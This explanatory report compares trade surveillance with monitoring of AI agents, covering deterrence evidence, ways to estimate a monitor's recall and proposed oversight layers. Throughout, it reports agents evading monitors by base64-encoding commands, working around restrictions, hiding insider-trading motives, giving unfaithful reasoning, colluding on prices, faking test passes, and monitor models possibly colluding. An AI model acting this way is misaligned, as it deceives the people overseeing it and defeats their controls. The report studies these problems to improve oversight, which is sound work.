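If surveillance deters people, counting the cases it catches will understate its value. Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2013), in *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading*, looked for deterrence by comparing 22 stock exchanges in 17 countries from 2003 to 2011. They scored each exchange on how detailed its trading rules were and how many kinds of manipulation it monitored. Their main estimates are for a one-standard-deviation rise in a score, which is a typical difference between exchanges.

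| Higher score for | Suspected insider trading cases | Profit per suspected case |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of trading rules | 23% fewer | 53% higher |
| Breadth of surveillance | 67% fewer | 26% higher without the US exchanges, 120% higher with them |

The researchers' explanation is that people who expect to be caught take the risk only when the profit is large. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the change in total suspected profits. They would be 27 to 58% lower with broader surveillance, but about 17% higher with more detailed rules, because the increase in profit per case outweighs the fall in cases.

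Surveillance may not have caused the whole difference. Exchanges with broad surveillance may also have better courts, richer investors or stricter brokers. The study adjusts for some of these factors, but it can't adjust for those it didn't measure. The surveillance score counts how many kinds of manipulation an exchange monitors but doesn't measure how well it monitors them. J.P. Morgan's alerts, for example, covered spoofing and layering but missed nearly all the orders on one exchange.

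The measure of abuse is another problem. The study counted a case as suspected if the share price moved by more than three standard deviations around a news announcement and no other news explained the move. If surveillance led insiders to trade in ways that moved the price less, the number of suspected cases would fall even if just as many insiders were trading. The study appeared in a journal two years later as *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (2015), with "suspected" added to the title. The list of cases came partly from SMARTS, which grew out of Aitken's work and had a commercial interest in the subject.

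The study's best evidence on cause comes from a change in European Union rules in November 2007. The EU imposed the change on all its members, so it wasn't a response to a scandal on any one exchange. Suspected cases per million trades then fell by 44% on the affected exchanges (from 2.62 to 1.46) and by 32% on the others (from 4.39 to 2.98), although the others had the larger absolute fall. After adjusting for other factors, Aitken and colleagues attribute a fall of about 26% to the new rules. However, the financial crisis began at about the same time and may have affected European markets differently. The EU also mainly changed rules, so the results provide little separate evidence about surveillance.

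Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also found deterrence. In their model, a 1% increase in a regulator's budget reduces closing-price manipulation by 2% and raises the prosecution rate by 1.5%. This estimate relies mostly on budget growth over time, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of it.

### What the number of suspicion reports shows

The FCA's count of suspicious transaction and order reports has fallen since 2018. The earlier figures come from MoneyAge's *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019* and A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS Report*.

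| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,926 |
| 2019 | 5,455 |
| 2024 | 4,528 |
| 2025 | 3,806 |

The number of reports depends on how much abuse occurs, how much of it firms detect and how readily they report a suspicion. If abuse fell from 10,000 cases a year to 8,000 while firms' detection rate improved from 30% to 45%, the number of reports would rise from 3,000 to 3,600. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude that abuse was increasing.

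Firms' willingness to report has changed before. An undated Risk.net article, *Surge in FCA suspicious transactions reports*, describes an increase from 28 reports a month to 117 over five years, which the law firm Pinsent Masons attributed to firms' growing fear of penalties. A fall in reports can also have more than one cause. The FCA suggested that reports may have declined in 2019 because some firms had taken "more robust steps" themselves. A firm that drops a suspicious client, for instance, has nothing more to report about that client. But reports would also fall if an alert stopped working.

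From 2024 to 2025, reports fell by 16% while the market cleanliness statistic rose. This could reflect more insider dealing and worse detection, or cleaner trading and more leaks to the press.

Of the 2025 reports, 3,421 concerned shares, 187 commodities, 173 bonds and 25 currencies. There may be less abuse in bonds, or firms may be worse at finding it, as Firm B was with its faulty alert. The consultancy ACA Group takes the second view in *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*, which describes under-reporting in bonds and currencies. It also states that over 70% of market abuse investigations start from these reports. If firms rarely report abuse in bonds, the FCA will therefore open few investigations into it, and the low number of cases may look like evidence that little occurs.

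### Estimating an agent monitor's recall from two sources

The developer of an agent monitor has the same difficulty. One way to estimate the missing cases is to compare two sources. Suppose a monitor finds n1 cases, staff report n2 cases, and m cases appear in both lists. If staff notice cases independently of the monitor, their reports are like a random sample of all cases. The share of that sample that the monitor also found, m / n2, is then an estimate of its recall. Dividing n1 by this share gives an estimate of the total number of cases:

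N = n1 × n2 / m

Biologists use the same formula to count wild animals, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the monitor finds 40 cases in a month and staff report 10, all of which the monitor also found. The formula gives 40 × 10 / 10 = 40 cases in total, so the monitor appears to have perfect recall. If the monitor had found only five of the staff's cases, the estimate would have been 80 cases and a recall of 50%.

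The perfect score could be badly wrong. Here is one possible reality behind it.

| Type of case | Real cases | Monitor found | Staff reported | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Concealed | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The monitor's true recall is 20%, but the formula gives 100% because the monitor and the staff both catch obvious cases, such as a deleted folder, and both miss concealed ones. OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged everything its employees had reported has the same limitation. Even if the two sources were independent, ten out of ten is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 69% to 100%.

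The second source should therefore detect different things from the first. Complaints from outside the company might help, as might comparing agents' claims with the company's own records. The ideal source is a random sample of runs that people read in full, provided a careful reader can recognise the misconduct. But when misconduct is rare, the sample has to be very large. If one run in 10,000 contains prohibited conduct, a sample of 1,000 runs would include no cases about 90% of the time, and finding ten would require reading roughly 100,000.

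A developer can also borrow from detection-controlled estimation by comparing settings where detection should differ but behaviour shouldn't. Suppose the monitor finds misconduct in one run in 1,000 when it can read the agent's reasoning, and in one run in 5,000 when it can't. If the agents and tasks are otherwise the same, the monitor's recall without the reasoning is at most 20%, because its recall with the reasoning can't exceed 100%. A developer can't tell from this comparison how many cases the monitor misses in both settings.

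### How many seeded tests are enough?

Seeded tests avoid the problem of an unknown total because the developer knows how many examples it inserted. Getting a useful estimate of recall takes far more examples than checking data feeds does.

| Seeded examples | Caught | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 55% to almost 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
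| 100 | 90 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

For a recall of p and a margin of error of h, the number of examples needed is roughly:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / h²

With p at 0.9, a margin of five percentage points requires about 140 examples and a margin of three requires about 380.

These calculations assume that the examples are independent. If a developer writes 20 scenarios and has an AI model produce 50 versions of each, a monitor that misses one version of a scenario will probably miss others. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between versions, the 1,000 examples provide only as much information as about 64 independent ones. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recalculated their margins of error to allow for a similar problem, since their 184 instances came from eight legal cases. A developer with a fixed budget should usually add more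 scenarios instead of more versions of each.

The result also depends on which kinds of misconduct the developer seeds. Suppose a monitor has a different recall for each of three kinds.

| Kind of misconduct | Monitor's recall | Share of seeded examples | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data without permission | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| Copying passwords in small steps | 60% | 15% | 30% |
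| Falsely reporting that a test passed | 30% | 5% | 50% |

The seeded test would show 89% recall, but the monitor would catch only 53% of real cases. Adding more examples in the same proportions would make the 89% estimate more precise but no closer to 53%. The developer doesn't know the real proportions, so it should publish recall separately for each kind of prohibited conduct. Even then, the test would not measure recall for a fourth kind that nobody thought to include.

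Separate recall figures also help the developer interpret what the monitor finds in real use. If the monitor's recall for stolen passwords is 60% and it finds 12 real cases, there were probably about 20. If its recall for false test reports is 30% and it finds none, there could still have been several. With that recall, it would have about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of missing all of eight independent cases.

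## Where does the comparison between traders and AI agents break down?

AI agents are harder to monitor than traders in some ways, mostly because of the range of things they can do, and easier in others, mostly because developers control the agents' software.

| | Traders | AI agents | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Orders with a few standard fields | Commands, code, messages and clicks | Harder |
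| Rules | Law and precedent | Often a developer's policy or a user's unstated wishes | Harder to judge, easier to enforce |
| Deterrents | Fines and prison | None that clearly works on the agent | Harder |
| Evidence of intent | Orders and a few messages | Written reasoning, often for every step | Easier if the reasoning is faithful |
| Investigation | Nobody can rerun the past | Developers can pause, copy and replay agents | Easier |
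| Monitor | Unrelated to the trader | Often a similar AI model | Harder |

### Actions without standard fields

A stock order specifies the stock, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell, and the exchange rejects any order that doesn't fit this format. Surveillance software reads the same fields as the computer that matches orders, so a spoofer can't write an order that the exchange can process but the software can't interpret.

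Unlike a trader, an AI agent can sometimes change the form in which its actions are recorded. OpenAI has caught coding agents encoding their commands in base64 to get around monitors. Base64 text looks like random letters and digits to a person, but a computer can decode it instantly. An agent can also delete the same folder with a typed command, a short program or a few clicks, so there is no single kind of record for a rule like the layering alert to count.

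Developers can restore some structure by giving agents narrow tools. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a design in which the agent can't place orders itself. It fills in a form stating the trade it wants, and ordinary software checks the agent's identity, mandate and approvals before authorising that exact trade. In a small test, an agent with direct access accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The form-based design accepted none and still passed all eight legitimate requests. The same design could work for payments, but a task like writing software can't be reduced to a form with six fields.

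### Rules that depend on what the user wanted

Statutes and past cases define spoofing, but many rules for agents are much vaguer. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the one test that fails. Most users would object, but a few might have planned to delete that test anyway. The record of the action doesn't show which kind of user made the request.

Precision and recall depend on who labels the examples. Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed about many of the same actions. A developer that reports 90% recall should also say whose labels it used.

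Enforcement, on the other hand, is simpler for AI agents. Financial regulators told Comerton-Forde and Putniņš that they often detect manipulation but can't prove intent. A developer can stop an agent on suspicion and rewrite its policy the same afternoon. But the same company writes the rule, runs the agent and decides whether the agent broke the rule, whereas a broker can't decide for itself that layering is acceptable.

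### Deterrence and liability

A trader considering spoofing has to weigh the profit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. For an agent, the penalty has no obvious value, because the agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison.

Surveillance of some traders seems to improve the behaviour of the rest, but a developer shouldn't assume that monitoring will do the same among AI agents. Some experiments appear to show deterrence, including a simulated auction, reviewed by Ren and colleagues, in which AI sellers colluded less under regulatory oversight. However, the sellers colluded more under pressure from an authority figure, so they may have been responding to whatever their prompts emphasised.

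A developer can correct the fault in an AI agent. When OpenAI rewrote instructions that had encouraged its agents to work around restrictions, similar incidents became less frequent. One correction can change every copy of an agent, so even a weak monitor can be useful against common faults. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each case, independently of the others. It then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of 20 cases of the same fault, but only a 10% chance of catching misconduct that happens once.

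Penalties can also influence the people who deploy the agent. The SEC fined Knight Capital, not its order-routing program. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules even when it uses another company's algorithm. Its contract should let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

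In regulated trading, regulators have an obvious party to penalise. When an AI agent causes harm elsewhere, one company may have trained the model, another may have written the agent's instructions, and a user may have made the request that led to the harm. Courts can hold a developer or operator liable, but the parties may dispute who was responsible. A penalty also encourages better monitoring only if the company expects the penalty to exceed what it saves by neglecting the problem.

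### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Agents often write down their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's monitor reads it. Surveillance analysts rarely have such a record for traders. Investigators at J.P. Morgan had to search years of chat messages for a few in which traders discussed their spoofing.

The stated reason may not be the real one, though. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, play a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs, GPT-4 traded on the information, and it usually hid its motive from its manager. Even the most strongly worded ban on illegal trading didn't quite eliminate the behaviour.

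An agent may be more candid in its private reasoning than in its report to a manager, but that reasoning can mislead too. In one test from a contest where six AI models traded real money, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In another study, models classified financial data and explained which facts had mattered, but their explanations didn't match what had driven their answers. Ren and colleagues summarise these studies briefly and read some of the research in their survey only as abstracts or summaries, so the details deserve some caution.

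Faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct. In a study of AI models that set prices, the most collusive model openly wrote that it intended to cooperate, although its reasoning was otherwise unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price, and a monitor that checked only for faithful reasoning would have cleared it.

Training can also change what an agent writes. Rewarding a model for profitable trades, for example, shapes its written reasoning as well as its decisions. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company's current models seem to have little control over their written reasoning, which makes it hard for them to hide a plan there. OpenAI is trying to train models to obscure their reasoning so that it can test its monitors on them.

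For now, incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent deliberately broke a rule. Suppose also that 60% of deliberate breaches leave incriminating reasoning and 1% of innocent runs contain something that looks incriminating. Finding such reasoning raises the probability to 87%, and finding none lowers it to about 4%. If only 10% of deliberate breaches left incriminating reasoning, finding none would lower the probability only to about 9%.

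### Pausing, copying and replaying

An investigator can test what caused an AI agent's decision by rerunning it, which is impossible with a human trader. In the earlier example, an employee bought 500 shares after hearing about the £13 takeover bid. If the buyer had been an AI agent, an investigator could restore its memory and data from that morning and run it many times with and without the tip. If the agent bought the shares in 90 of 100 runs with the tip and 12 of 100 without it, the tip would have caused most of the purchases in the runs that included it, even if the agent gave another reason.

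The investigator needs many runs because an agent doesn't always make the same decision when given the same input. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs in three financial tasks. The most advanced models were between 50% and 96% repeatable. Smaller models almost always repeated their decisions, but only 20% to 42% of those decisions were accurate.

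The investigator also needs the same version of the model, which its supplier may have replaced without notice. If the agent used a website that has since changed, the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier version. Even a complete record may not reveal the cause of a failure. On a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

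### Monitors related to the agents they watch

When an OpenAI researcher posted online about the company's internal monitor, a reader objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to monitor itself. The reader suggested that if such a model really began to scheme, it would "just decide not to snitch".

The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for it and measure it, but thought that, on balance, it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models. The misconduct OpenAI sees mostly comes from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Another reader warned that small models trained on the output of larger ones might inherit their faults.

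The researcher's answer is reasonable for the misconduct OpenAI has seen so far. An agent that is too eager to finish its work isn't necessarily trying to protect other copies of itself. The answer is less reassuring for a model that deliberately hides its aims, and using several monitors may add less protection than expected. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of cases get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of the cases that the first misses, 6% get past both.

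AI models seem to make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A developer who uses two monitors can check for this problem by testing the second on examples the first missed.

Adding a different kind of detector may help. In Ren and colleagues' simulated market, AI monitors relied on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names cut the monitors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on labelled examples outperformed the AI monitors, much as Advani's small classifier did.

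An agent can also try to influence its monitor. After receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one OpenAI agent began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but writing instructions might also be a way to influence a monitor, which has to read whatever the agent writes. A spoofer's order contains only a few numbers and codes, which could not make a surveillance program ignore it.

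### A four-layer proposal

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, December 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance, with spoofing by trading agents as its case study.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Beside each model | The firm | Checks behaviour within milliseconds and can slow or isolate the model |
| Across the firm | The firm | Combines orders from all its agents to find spoofing divided among them |
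| Across the market | Regulators | Looks for patterns in anonymised data from many firms |
| Audit | Independent auditors | Provides outside checks on the firm's models and controls |

The arrangement makes sense for detecting schemes that no single firm can see. If a spoofer divided the work among agents at three brokers, only the market-wide layer could connect their orders. Kurshan and colleagues also recommend building the layers from varied, independent components, so that one fault or attack doesn't disable them all. This would reduce the danger of using closely related monitors.

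The researchers didn't build the four-layer system or test it in a real firm. Their case study combines earlier simulations, mainly Wang and Wellman's disguised manipulator and Byrd's agent that learned to spoof, and explains where similar detectors could fit. It doesn't show how many false alerts the layers would produce together, or what would happen if two of them disagreed.

Kurshan and colleagues are also more optimistic about the earlier results than the data justify. They write that Wang and Wellman's manipulator eventually had to become an honest market maker, but its misleading orders still moved the price after they stopped being profitable. Byrd's agent may only have learned a milder form of manipulation that the recogniser missed.

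A check running beside the model might act within milliseconds but still miss spoofing at first, because a spoofer's first order may look legitimate until the spoofer cancels it. The proposal would also use the detectors' output to influence what agents learn, which could teach the agents to evade the detectors.

### Controls from high-frequency trading

The evidence for automatic halts and fixed limits is more direct, although it also comes from simulation. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading agents. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the AI model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the model.

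The researchers then gave three recent AI models a fake headline about a share the models held, and all three sold their entire position. The models also sold everything when given the text of a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

In a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each of the 400 agents sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for shares in large companies didn't start in any of 300 runs. In a separate test with no fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

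These results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones. Commercial trading products may have better controls than academic designs, and real agents might not all act at once. Still, Knight Capital's experience also supports the need for a limit outside the model, because staff could see the positions growing but no automatic control stopped the orders. A developer could cap the number of files an agent can delete in an hour. But the experiment doesn't show that such limits would stop an agent from misleading a customer or secretly weakening a program, because either could take only a few actions.

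### What order records leave out when an AI agent trades

The US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The agents' orders have the usual fields and go through the usual surveillance, but how much an investigator can learn from those records has changed.

Ren and colleagues write that the order trail shows what an agent ordered, "but no longer why". Order records never directly showed a human trader's motives either. But if a conventional algorithm placed the order, an investigator could read its written rules, check its positions against the firm's books and rerun the same version. An AI agent may have no written trading rules, may keep its own beliefs in memory and may decide differently when rerun.

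Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented trade in NVIDIA shares. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline reporting an upgrade and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5. By day 9 it has lost money. The order records show two ordinary purchases but not the stored belief that connects them to the altered headline. The agent also believes it owns 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the second order was only partly filled.

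To reconstruct an agent's trading decision, an investigator would need the agent's timestamped inputs, its reasoning, the purpose of each order, the model's version and settings, and any human approvals. No study in the survey recorded more than three of these five items. US rules require brokers to protect electronic records against undetected changes, but they don't settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records the broker must keep.

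### How regulators treat AI trading agents

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Regulators still expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for these systems. The guidance isn't binding and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

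Banks therefore still couldn't ignore the risks of AI agents under the exclusion, but they had little detail on how to test one. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by July, examiners were asking banks about AI governance and kill switches in every routine examination. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

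The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). Despite the name, it covers the technologies that earlier rules called artificial intelligence, including those banks use in market activities. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying an agent's risk by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the agent. By this standard, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced AI model that only drafts internal documents. The framework doesn't create new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

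ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, even if a person approves each order. An agent that chooses the size of an order would therefore be subject to the existing rules on testing, limits and kill switches. An agent that only suggests an investment to a human trader would not, provided the trader doesn't use an algorithm to carry it out. ESMA's briefing on this is not binding, but the main rules it explains are law.

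ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an AI system can add up to a major untested change, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. An agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, because such explanations have often proved unreliable. A firm could make a better case by rerunning the agent with different inputs and showing which ones changed its orders.

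The EU's AI Act currently adds little because it doesn't classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

### Would cybersecurity or aviation be a better model?

Someone could reasonably argue that trade surveillance is the wrong comparison. An AI agent with passwords and access to a company's computers resembles a user on a network more than a trader on an exchange. Security teams already deal with open-ended actions, disguised commands and stolen credentials. They isolate risky programs and limit what each user can reach, without first proving intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were breaking into computer systems, which is what security teams try to prevent.

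Cybersecurity also deals better than trade surveillance with agents that someone else has deceived. The three models that sold their shares after a fake headline weren't trying to manipulate anything, so a surveillance team looking for a dishonest trader would have examined the wrong party. A security team would have tried to find out where the headline came from.

In aviation, investigators use flight recorders to find out why an accident happened, and regulators can ground every aircraft with the same fault. With AI agents, finding and correcting the fault this way may be more useful than assigning blame, because fines don't deter an agent and one fault can affect thousands of copies. Trade surveillance also has a poor record of catching misconduct, which makes it a questionable model to copy.

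Cybersecurity is probably the better guide to what an agent should be able to access. But most of the misconduct that OpenAI's monitor found came from agents with legitimate access, doing assigned work. Security teams also look for misuse by authorised staff, but trade surveillance has concentrated on this problem for decades. A spoofer is allowed to place an order and to cancel it, and the misconduct shows only when those actions are viewed together. Relying on a security response alone is also dangerous. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff repaired the damaged service without recognising what the activity revealed about the agents' behaviour.

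Aviation is a good model for investigating known failures, but it offers less help in finding hidden ones. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas an agent's false report of a refund may go unnoticed until the customer complains. Someone has to find that run among thousands of ordinary ones before an investigation can begin.
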